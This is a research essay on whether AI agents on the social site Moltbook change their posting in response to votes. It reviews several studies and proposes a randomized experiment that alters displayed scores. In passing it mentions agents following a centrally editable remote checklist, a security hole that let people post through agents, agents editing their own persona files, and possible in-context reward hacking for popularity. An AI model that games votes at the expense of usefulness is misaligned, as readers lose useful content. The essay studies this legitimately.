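People also have a rough sense of how well their posts usually do. To have the same sense, Wren would have to keep earlier scores in its notes. Its karma is a poor substitute, because Wren can't tell from a total of 45 whether the votes came this week or last month.

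People and agents may also respond to votes for different reasons. Reddit users who lost karma posted until they had won it back, apparently because they cared about their standing. An agent may behave as if it cares, as the reasoning models Jung tested did when the prompt said that their choices would be public, but that concern has to come from its training or instructions. People who get no response on a site also tend to leave, so the remaining users' posts can come to match what voters like even if no individual has changed. An agent that gets no response keeps posting until its owner stops it.

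Two of the human results depend less on how the person posting responds to votes. Brady's participants picked up a network's style from 12 tweets before they had received any likes, and language models also readily imitate examples in their context. Muchnik's extra upvote influenced only the readers. If voters on a forum for agents follow visible counts, as the agents in the song experiment did, a post by Wren that happened to get early votes could keep gaining more even if Wren never looked at the score.

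Researchers can tell more easily whether an agent has seen its feedback than whether a person has. Lambert and colleagues did not know whether authors had noticed their success, and Oda and colleagues could be sure that a recipient had seen the award only if the person wrote back. In both studies, people who never saw the feedback may have diluted the measured effect. With Wren, researchers could check a log of its context to see which scores it had read before it wrote again.

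## What votes and karma measure on Moltbook

Whether Wren could learn anything useful from its votes on Moltbook depends on why other agents upvote posts. Their reasons may have little to do with how good a post is.

### The site and its present state

Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment, vote and follow one another. People can read the site but may not post. In March, six weeks after the launch, Meta announced that it was buying Moltbook and that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join its AI division (Sobhan, 2026, *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*).

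*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents, up to 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were publishing about 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new agents were joining in each day. Most of the research on voting covers February and March, when the site was much busier and full of spam.

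An owner connects an agent to Moltbook by installing an instruction file, skill.md. This file describes what agents can do on the site and includes an instruction to add a line to the agent's heartbeat file. From then on, the agent downloads a second file, Moltbook's checklist, every 30 minutes and follows it. Because agents download the checklist again each time, Moltbook can give nearly all of them new instructions at once by editing that one file. A third file, rules.md, sets limits on activity.

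### How far people steer the agents

Owners write their agents' instructions and can tell them to post at any moment. In Moltbook's first days, a security hole also let people post directly through any agent's account. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time. By contrast, *Form Without Function* reports that 99.99% of the 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked to agents controlled only one agent. Both counts may be correct, because most registered agents never posted and one person can open many X accounts. About 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description.

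Li (2026) tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts in *The Moltbook Illusion*. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person's prompts arrive irregularly. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

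These percentages probably understate autonomy. Suppose an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts on each visit with probability p. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then

√(1 − p).

An agent that posts on one visit in ten scores 0.95 even if nobody interferes with it. It would have to post on more than three visits in four to score below 0.5. A single interruption can also raise the score. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours during the two weeks Li studied. An agent with thirty gaps of 4 hours and one of 44 scores about 1.3, so a perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced unless the calculation excluded the shutdown.

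Li also used the shutdown as a test, because owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That suggests agents with irregular timing have more attentive owners, but an owner who quickly restores an agent's access is not necessarily telling it what to write.

*Form Without Function* found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of its study. It took this as a sign of automated scripts because these agents often acted several times a minute. Li also found four scripted accounts that produced 32% of all comments until Moltbook intervened. People and scripts clearly shaped much of the early activity, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Posting times also don't show who was behind the votes.

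### Few votes and almost no downvotes

The largest study of the votes is *Form Without Function*, which covers the 40 days from 27 January to 9 March.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1,312,238 | 6.7 million |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Wren's invented scores of 2, 40 and 3 were higher than most posts would get, since the median post got no votes. Downvotes made up about 0.6% of votes on posts, compared with 10% to 20% on Reddit. They did not become more common later, as De Marzo and colleagues reported that they made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes over eight months.

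Without downvotes, a post's score is its number of upvotes. A post that nobody read and a post that many agents read and disliked can both have a score of zero. An agent that writes something false or harmful will rarely find out from its score. *Form Without Function* used an automatic classifier to label about 2.5 million posts and comments. The ten accounts with the most harmful material had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

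That upvote total makes these accounts look more popular than they were. They had published roughly 276,000 posts and comments, which earned an average of 0.3 upvotes each, compared with 0.9 across the whole sample. This comparison is uncertain, because comments earn far fewer upvotes than posts and these accounts may have written mostly comments. But the figures show how an agent can collect thousands of upvotes by publishing a lot.

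### What the zeros leave out

The 53.9% of posts without upvotes include a lot of spam. The "general" community held 63.4% of all posts, and 64.1% of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. These messages numbered about 533,000, or 41% of all posts on the site. If none of them received an upvote, only 22% of the remaining posts went without one. The true figure is probably higher, since some token messages may have had upvotes, but agents seem to have voted on ordinary posts much more often than the 53.9% figure suggests.

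The study's other totals point the same way. About 80% of the posts with at least one comment also had an upvote, compared with 23% of posts without comments. De Marzo and colleagues, who excluded posts flooded with spam comments, found an upvote on 86% of the posts that had comments. *Form Without Function* describes comments and upvotes as "completely decoupled", which is too strong. It reports a correlation of 0.317 between them, and De Marzo and colleagues found that a post's average number of upvotes grows with its number of comments, n, roughly as

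n^0.79.

On Moltbook, a post with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, it would have about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues found that neither downvotes, the post's age nor the author's standing explained the difference. Agents' upvotes rise with the attention a post gets, but more slowly than people's do.

### Length, quality and karma

*Form Without Function* concludes that votes do not reflect quality, mainly because the content of a post barely predicts its upvotes. Upvotes have a correlation of 0.063 with the number of words and 0.018 with whether the post contains a link. But a post is not necessarily better for being longer or containing a link, so both correlations could be close to zero even if votes tracked quality perfectly.

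The correlation also understates the effect of length. One post received 7,858 upvotes while the average was 2.4, and a few such extremes can hide any pattern among ordinary posts. Even if the longer half of the posts had received every upvote, the correlation between upvotes and belonging to that half could not have been higher than about 0.33. In the same study, only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer got a response, compared with 84.8% of posts with at least 500 words. Length seems to affect at least whether a post is noticed, although the shortest posts presumably include much of the token spam.

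Karma is even less reliable than votes on single posts. The median agent had 1 point and the average agent 29. The Gini coefficient measures such inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one holder has almost everything. *Form Without Function* gives the coefficient for karma as 0.966 in one place and 0.935 in another, and either value means that a tiny minority held almost all the karma. The coefficient for upvotes on posts was about 0.78. After removing spam, *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* found values between 0.52 and 0.72 for upvotes in the first three weeks, so spam probably accounts for some of the inequality among posts.

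The highest karma totals can't have come from ordinary voting. The agent in first place had about 235,000 points but only four posts. If each post had matched the site's record of 7,858 upvotes, the four would have earned about 31,000 points. Upvotes on comments are unlikely to account for the rest, because all the comments on the site together had about 851,000. The five agents with the most karma averaged ten posts each and together held 551,000 points, roughly a sixth of all karma in the sample. The researchers conclude that these points were allocated from outside the voting system. An agent that used Moltbook's karma leaderboard to learn what succeeds would have studied accounts that did not earn their places by posting.

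Below the very top, agents with more karma tend to get more attention. Posts by agents with more than 1,000 karma points got a response 95.8% of the time and averaged 7.93 upvotes. This relationship is partly circular because karma is largely a sum of upvotes. The study cannot show whether readers treat an agent differently because of its karma.

### Did agents upvote only when the checklist told them to?

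*Form Without Function* attributes the lack of votes to how agents were instructed. Commenting was a step in the checklist that agents carried out every 30 minutes, while upvoting good posts was only advice in skill.md. On this account, agents follow the checklist and ignore advice elsewhere, so upvotes stayed rare until around 1 March, when Moltbook rewrote the checklist to tell agents to upvote every post or comment they "genuinely enjoy".

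The researchers tested this with 41 archived copies of the instruction files. They found six changes and compared activity in the week before each one with activity in the week after, though they had only four days of data after the last change. A limit on comments introduced on 31 January had no visible effect. The table shows the other five changes.

| Date | Change | Measure | Before | After |
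|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Checklist every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on new agents | Posts and comments on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 14 February | Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| 25 February | Puzzle to solve before a post appears; freer following | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
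| About 1 March | New checklist with an upvoting step | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| About 1 March | Same | Posts with an upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| About 1 March | Same | Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |

The upvoting figures hardly support the explanation. The new step applied to both posts and comments, but the share of posts with an upvote fell slightly. The share of comments with one rose by less than half a percentage point, which the paper presents as a 10.7% increase. The latest posts had less time to collect votes, which could hide part of an increase, but agents were also publishing about half as many posts, which should have made each post more likely to get an upvote. More importantly, 62.5% of posts already had an upvote in the week before the change, when upvoting was still only advice.

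The drop in posting after 1 March looks more convincing, because the new checklist also told agents not to post "just because it's been a while". But the week used for comparison came right after the puzzle was introduced on 25 February, when posting had nearly tripled. Some of the drop may be the end of that surge, and posting remained higher than it had been before 25 February.

The ban on cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Cryptocurrency posts in "general" fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. All other posts there therefore fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to about 7,500, although the ban did not apply to them. A flood of automated posts had peaked on 11 and 12 February, just before the ban, and its end probably explains most of both declines.

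The limits on new agents are hard to interpret for a different reason. They allowed three posts and 20 comments on the first day, but newcomers still averaged 3.57 posts after the limits took effect, so some exceeded the post limit. The number of new agents in the comparison also rose from 24,478 to 68,629. Many of the later arrivals may have been token-posting programs that never commented, which would have lowered the average number of comments even without the limits.

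None of these comparisons has a control group. Every agent received the new files at about the same time, while spam waves, shutdowns and a shrinking population were also changing the site. Moltbook could find out whether the upvoting step changes how agents vote by giving a random half of them a checklist with that step and the other half the same checklist without it. The checklist may well explain why agents comment so much, since an agent that runs it every half-hour has many occasions to comment. The evidence that agents upvote only when explicitly told to is weak. They might rarely upvote comments for another reason, such as reading the list of posts without opening the discussions underneath.

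### What owners' settings change

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. All used the same custom checklist, whose fourth step was upvoting. The researchers varied the persona file of some agents, the model of others, and the operating rules and memory of the rest.

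The persona file had the largest effect on how much an agent wrote. An agent called Oracle, instructed to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one called Explainer averaged 261. Averages ranged from 96 to 216 words when the model was changed, and from 66 to 93 when the operating rules were changed. The persona also affected style. Contrarian, an agent built to argue, used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the agent with default settings.

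Each setting had only one agent, so ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the smaller differences. The study also did not report how many upvotes the agents gave or received. Counts of the upvotes they gave would have shown whether agents carry out an explicit upvoting step. Even so, if long posts are more likely to get a response, Explainer will tend to collect more upvotes than Oracle because of a file its owner wrote before it ever posted. A researcher who compares popular agents with unpopular ones could mistake the file's effect on scores for learning.

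The short descriptions on agents' public profiles are much less informative than their persona files. In *Form Without Function*, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their description. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) likewise found the descriptions almost useless for predicting which communities an agent would join (*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?*). The descriptions are typically about 33 characters long, so these results are weak evidence about whether agents with a detailed persona have preferences of their own.

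### Karma as a predictor

Li, Han and Zhang's study also contains the best evidence that votes carry some information. They used nine weeks of activity on Moltbook to recommend ten new communities to each agent, then checked whether the agent posted or commented in any of them in the tenth week. When they recommended the busiest communities, 4.4% of agents did so. More elaborate methods did no better, and methods designed to learn each agent's tastes did worse, even for agents with long histories.

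The researchers then changed how they counted past activity. Instead of treating every agent's presence in a community equally, they gave it a weight of

log(1 + k),

where k is the karma the agent had earned there. With this weighting, recommending the top communities worked for 9.4% of agents, more than twice as many as before. The best method, which recommends communities that share members with those an agent already visits, improved from 4.5% to 10.1%.

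Karma helps predict where agents will go next, but this has several possible explanations. An agent that earned no karma in a community gets a weight of log 1, or zero, and drops out of the count. Since token spam probably earned little karma, the weighting may work mainly as a spam filter. Moltbook may also display communities with many upvotes most prominently, so agents would go there whatever the quality of the posts. Li and colleagues could separate these explanations by removing the spam and then testing whether karma still improves the predictions.

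The weak results for personal taste also limit what an agent could learn from its votes. Li and colleagues suggest that agents lack distinct preferences partly because many run on the same few models. If so, Wren's own model could already predict much of what its readers like.

Upvotes on a Moltbook post are therefore a rough sign that other agents noticed it and that it is probably not token spam. A score of zero means very little because nearly all comments have that score, and the karma leaderboard is misleading. None of these studies compared votes with an independent assessment of quality, so there is no evidence that the more popular of two ordinary posts is the more useful one. Researchers could test this by having reviewers rate a random sample of posts without seeing the scores, then comparing the ratings with the votes among posts from the same community and hour, which would have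 had similar chances of being seen.

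## Whether agents on Moltbook adapt to votes

Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks reached opposite conclusions about whether agents change their behaviour in response to votes. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports that agents ignore community feedback, while *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that they "respond strongly to social rewards". Neither study included an experiment. Both used only records of what agents posted and how the posts scored, and they looked for different kinds of change.

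### Do later posts resemble the popular ones?

Li and colleagues analysed 290,251 posts by 38,830 agents, from Moltbook's launch to 8 February. They split each agent's posts, in order, into windows of ten and identified the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each window. They then checked whether the agent's next ten posts had moved towards the high-scoring posts and away from the low-scoring ones.

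To measure movement, they used a small language model that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of each group of posts. The distance between two averages is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The measure of adaptation, Net Progress, combines two changes in distance:

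Δ(top) = dist(next, top) − dist(current, top)

Δ(bottom) = dist(next, bottom) − dist(current, bottom)

Net Progress = Δ(bottom) − Δ(top)

Here "current" is the average of all ten posts in the window and "next" is the average of the following ten. Net Progress is positive if the agent moves towards what readers upvoted or away from what they ignored.

Suppose Wren writes five bug reports and five stories, and the embeddings of the two kinds are at right angles. The three most popular posts are stories, and the three least popular are bug reports. The average of the ten posts is a distance of 0.29 from each kind. If Wren's next ten posts are eight stories and two bug reports, their average is 0.03 from the stories and 0.76 from the bug reports. Net Progress is then (0.76 − 0.29) − (0.03 − 0.29), or 0.73. If Wren keeps writing five of each, Net Progress is zero.

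Some posts will resemble their successors by chance, so Li and colleagues also shuffled the scores within each window and calculated Net Progress again. Shuffling keeps the texts and their order but breaks any link between a post and its votes. The real values clustered around zero and overlapped almost exactly with the shuffled ones. The result was the same when the researchers compared short sequences of words instead of embeddings.

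Agents also seemed unaffected by posts they had commented on. The 20 posts an agent wrote after commenting on a post were no closer to it in meaning than the 20 it wrote before. The agents that posted most changed least between the first and second halves of their histories.

### What the null result leaves open

Tied scores weaken this test less than one might expect. If 53.9% of posts have no upvotes, as in *Form Without Function*'s data, about 88% of windows will contain more than three such posts. The bottom three are then an arbitrary choice among them, but this does little harm because the ones left out are no more popular. The split becomes meaningless when fewer than three posts have any upvotes, since the "popular" group then includes posts with none. That would happen in about 9% of windows if posts without upvotes were distributed at random. It probably happens more often for some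 agents, because upvotes are so unevenly distributed. However, Li's data end before the worst of the token spam, so posts without upvotes may have been rarer.

Sorting posts by rank also ignores how much more popular one post was than another. If Wren's best three posts have 40, 3 and 2 upvotes, the test gives them equal weight. If Wren then imitated only the post with 40 upvotes, it would move towards just one of the three posts in the popular group, and Net Progress would understate how much it had learned.

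Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about. A dry bug report and an alarming one about the same bug would have similar embeddings, so an agent could become much more dramatic without its embeddings changing much. The word sequences would reveal a stock phrase that an agent kept repeating, but not a change of tone expressed in different words. A change of tone was the clearest human response to likes in Brady's study of Twitter.

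That human response was also small, at a few per cent. Li and colleagues present their result as two overlapping graphs, without an average difference or a margin of error, so nobody could see a shift that small. The test also covers only agents that posted at least 20 times in under two weeks, while the average agent in the data had posted seven or eight times. The result is therefore good evidence against a large and common response among busy agents, but weak evidence against a response as small as people's.

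The timing of votes may also have hidden some adaptation. Earlier posts in a window would tend to score higher, because they had longer to collect votes and because agents responded to a shrinking share of posts after 5 February. If an agent's subjects drift at all, its next posts will be more like its recent, lower-scoring posts than its earlier ones. This pushes Net Progress below zero for reasons unrelated to learning. The shuffled comparison cannot correct for this, because shuffling also breaks the link between a post's score and its age. The bias is probably slight, given how little the busiest agents drifted.

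### Before and after the most popular post

Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets into a record of 148,335 agents and just over a million posts, from 27 January to 28 February. They compared each agent's behaviour before and after its highest-scoring post, which they treated as the agent's greatest reward.

Feng and colleagues first calculated what share of each agent's posts came after this peak. They then ranked about 45,000 agents by karma and took a moving average of the share over 100 agents. The average was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% at the midpoint of the ranking, where agents had 5 karma points. Below that, it varied erratically. They conclude that upvotes make agents, especially popular ones, post more.

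Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with its persona, meaning the description on its public profile. This analysis covered 9,214 agents with a description of at least 50 characters and at least three posts. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of posts and persona fell from 0.345 before the peak to 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71% of the agents. They interpret this as "identity drift" caused by social rewards.

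Both findings are compatible with Li's null result. An agent can post more often without changing what it writes, and its posts can become less like its profile without becoming more like its popular posts. If Wren's profile describes it as a bug reporter and its most popular post is a bug report, learning from votes would make its posts more like its profile. Persona similarity is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent has learned what readers like.

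### Why popular agents post more after their peak

Part of the pattern in posting is simple arithmetic. If an agent has n posts and the peak is in position k, then n − k posts come after it. If every position is equally likely, the average share of posts after the peak is

(n − 1)/(2n).

| Posts by the agent | Average share after a randomly placed peak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
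| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 50 | 49% |

The share expected by chance is always below 50% because the peak post counts towards the total but not towards the posts after it. This lowers the share most for agents with few posts. The 35% that Feng and colleagues found at the midpoint is what chance would produce for agents with three or four posts each. Agents with more karma have usually posted more, so the share should rise towards 50% up the ranking even if no agent reacts to votes.

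Chance placement can't explain 60%, but a peak is more likely to come early if votes become scarcer. Consider agents that made a fifth of their posts before 5 February. If all posts had the same chance of being the peak, it would fall in that early period 20% of the time. Suppose the more generous voting of the first days raises this to 40%. An early peak has on average 90% of the agent's posts after it and a later one has 40%, so the overall average is

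0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60.

Agents checked in more often from 5 February, which also gave those with an earlier peak more chances to post afterwards, regardless of what they had learned from their votes.

Ties could add to the effect. If two of an agent's ten posts share the top score and the analysis takes the earlier one as the peak, 63% of the posts will come after it on average. This matters most for agents whose best post has only one or two upvotes, which is a small reward.

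The ranking by karma raises a different problem. An agent that keeps posting also keeps collecting karma, so high karma may result from posting a lot after the peak rather than from greater sensitivity to rewards. The top of the ranking is also suspect, because the highest karma total is 14.6 million, more than three times the number of upvotes that *Form Without Function* counted on all posts and comments.

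*Do Agents Repair When Challenged – or Just Reply?* (2026) also shows that before-and-after comparisons can mislead. It examined how authors wrote after someone challenged them. On Reddit, challenged authors went on to write longer and more hedged comments than similar authors who had not been challenged. However, placebo checks, which look for the same change around events that should have no effect, suggested that much of this difference reflected which authors attracted challenges, rather than the effect of being challenged. On Moltbook, the same analysis found no change.

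Feng and colleagues could guard against such errors by pairing agents. Each agent with a very popular post would need a partner that joined at the same time, had posted equally often and, on the same day, published a post that got few votes. If both then posted at the same rate, the votes probably didn't affect how often they posted.

### Why posts drift away from profiles

Feng and colleagues' data show persona similarity falling over time even when votes are ignored. Among agents active for at least a week, the running average for posts and comments fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The running average includes the first day, so the average for days two to seven alone must be lower, at about 0.47 if agents wrote equal amounts each day. That is about 0.04 below the first day, which is nearly half the fall of 0.089 around the peak, and the comparison around the peak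 could span several weeks.

Introductions may explain some of this decline. The example post in an early version of Moltbook's skill.md, which Playbooks' *docs skill* reproduces with small changes, is titled "Hello Moltbook!" A new agent that follows the example will probably describe itself, so its first post will closely match its profile. Later posts will match less well even if nobody votes on them. An introduction affects the average most when an agent has only one or two other posts before its peak.

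The similarity scores are also puzzlingly low. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the profiles of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.491. Both averages in the peak analysis are lower. Taken literally, this means that agents' posts were less similar to their own profiles than to randomly chosen ones, even before the peak. The two analyses may differ in scale or in the texts they include, but Feng and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the figures don't show that agents had an identity that votes could erode.

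Token spam may matter more than any of this. Token commands, each a short line of code, make up 57.2% of Feng's dataset. On 9 February there were 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. Hardly any agent's profile resembles a line of code. If token commands had zero similarity to an agent's profile and its other posts stayed at 0.345, the agent's average would fall to 0.256 once token commands made up 26% of its later posts.

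It is unclear how many of the 9,214 agents joined in, so the spam might explain most of the drift or very little. Feng and colleagues could find out by excluding these posts, which a simple text search would find because their format is fixed. Li's data stop on 8 February, the day before the wave, so the spam could also be one reason the two studies disagree.

Feng and colleagues also found that agents with higher peak scores were more common among those that drifted away from their profiles, which is further evidence for an effect of votes. Agents may have drifted because they were responding to rewards. But the same pattern would appear if earlier peaks tended to be higher, because agents that peaked early had more time afterwards to drift and make token posts. Comparing agents that peaked on the same day would help to separate the two explanations.

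### Whether agents saw their own scores

Both studies measured the votes agents received, but the agents may not have seen them. In the version of the early instructions on Playbooks, the regular check-in consisted of reading the feed, engaging with other agents and posting. Agents could request their profiles, which included their karma, but this was not part of the check-in. According to *Form Without Function*, the checklist had no step for looking at one's own posts until about 1 March, after both datasets had ended.

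Agents on Moltbook seem to have rarely returned to their own posts. *Form Without Function* found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged – or Just Reply?* compared communities on Moltbook and Reddit, and found that the original author returned in at most 1.6% of cases on Moltbook and in 32% to 51% on Reddit. Agents can read a discussion without commenting, so these figures do not prove that authors never saw their scores.

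Some agents must have seen their own scores. A very popular post could appear with its score in the feed its author was reading, and owners could ask their agents to check their scores. A score might remain in an agent's context for some time after the agent read it. OpenClaw kept one session open across an agent's visits in the setup that Wilson and colleagues used.

This uncertainty affects both conclusions. Li's agents may have ignored their votes or never read them. Feng's explanation requires agents to have learned of their success, which the instructions made unlikely for most posts. However, an agent was most likely to come across its most popular post in the feed, so Feng and colleagues chose the posts most likely to have an effect.

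Since about March, agents have received more information about their own standing. The new checklist starts with a request for a page called /home. According to a third-party guide, Implexa's *moltbook-interact*, this page lists the agent's karma, its unread notifications and new comments on its posts. The guide tells agents to answer those comments first and says this builds karma. In a log published by ChatBotKit, a vendor of agent software, a demonstration agent following such a routine found five unread notifications on two of its posts and replied to the comments.

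According to the guide, /home gives an agent's total karma but not the score of each post, so an agent could link a rise in karma to a particular post only if it had noted the earlier total.

Comments are easier to learn from than votes, but agents showed little sign of learning from them early on. In *Emergent Decentralized Regulation in a Purely Synthetic Society*, Manik and Wang (2026) tested whether agents gave fewer instructions to others after someone replied with a warning or correction. They compared an agent's next 5, 10 or 20 contributions with the rest of its writing. Agents gave slightly fewer instructions, but the change was not statistically significant. The archive held only 5,712 comments, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

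Researchers could learn more by repeating Li's test on existing posts from after March, when agents regularly saw their karma. They would also need to know each post's score at the time its author wrote the next one, because later votes cannot have influenced that next post. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) could help because it stores the site's activity in dated batches. It contains only 1,174 posts with scores above 100, so it would still provide little evidence about very large rewards.

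### A randomized test

An experiment could settle the question by changing the scores an agent reads while leaving the real votes alone. Researchers would run a group of agents with the same model, persona and checklist. At each check-in, a small program between the agent and Moltbook would fetch the agent's last ten posts and their scores. It would then do one of three things, depending on the group to which the researchers had randomly assigned the agent:

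- show the true scores;
- show the same scores shuffled among the ten posts;
- show the posts without scores.

The group with shuffled scores provides the cleanest test. Li and colleagues shuffled scores after the agents had finished posting, whereas this experiment would shuffle them before the agent read them. The researchers would shuffle once for each window of ten posts and keep those scores in place until the agent had written ten more. They would then calculate Net Progress from the scores the agent had seen. Because those scores have nothing to do with the posts' content, age or real popularity, Net Progress would average zero if the agent ignored them. A clearly positive average could come only from the agent's response to the scores.

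The experiment would not have to be very large. Researchers need about 8(σ/δ)² comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of δ in Net Progress, where σ is the standard deviation of Net Progress between windows. Detecting a shift one-tenth the size of σ would take about 800 comparisons, which 80 agents that each posted ten times a day would supply in 11 days.

A separate trial could test Feng's claim about posting. The program would randomly select half the agents and, on a random day for each, add 40 upvotes to the displayed score of one of that agent's ordinary posts. The researchers would then count how many posts every agent published over the next week. Because the agents and days would be chosen at random, neither the arithmetic of peaks nor a change in Moltbook's instructions could produce a difference between the two halves. The same trial could measure persona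 similarity, with any token posts counted separately.

The program would have to alter the score everywhere the agent might see it, including the feed and the karma total on /home. Comments would still be genuine, which could weaken the effect if an agent noticed that a supposedly popular post had no replies. The researchers should also log the agent's notes and any changes to its own instructions, because lessons from votes may persist there. Wilson and colleagues did not let their agents edit their own persona files, after reports that other agents' personalities had changed this way.

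A simpler experiment would give agents real extra upvotes, as researchers have done with people. In *Good Question!* (2026), one added upvote made people 2.5 percentage points more likely to ask another question within four weeks, a relative increase of 9.2%. A second upvote had no additional effect. But a real upvote can also move a post up the page and attract comments, so an agent might respond to the extra attention without reading its score. Such an experiment would therefore measure the full effect of a vote on a working site, whereas changing only the displayed score would isolate the effect of reading it.

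To learn whether any adaptation is good, the researchers would also need reviewers to rate the later posts without knowing the scores or the groups. If agents with true scores wrote more popular but less useful posts than agents without scores, that would be in-context reward hacking on a live platform.

The researchers should also vary the checklist. Half the agents in each group could receive a line telling them to learn from their scores, while the other half would see the scores without comment. If only the first half responded, that would mean agents can use votes but do not do so unprompted. Most of the laboratory experiments on learning from rewards told the model to raise its score, so they don't show whether an ordinary forum agent would respond to votes without being told to.

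No one appears to have published a trial like this with language agents by early December 2026. The closest is Wilson's study, which varied agents' settings instead of their votes. In that study, the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 stayed in a single community all week, while the default agent, which ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, posted or commented in eight. Such a large difference between models could easily hide an effect of votes, so each model would need its own groups with true, shuffled and hidden scores.
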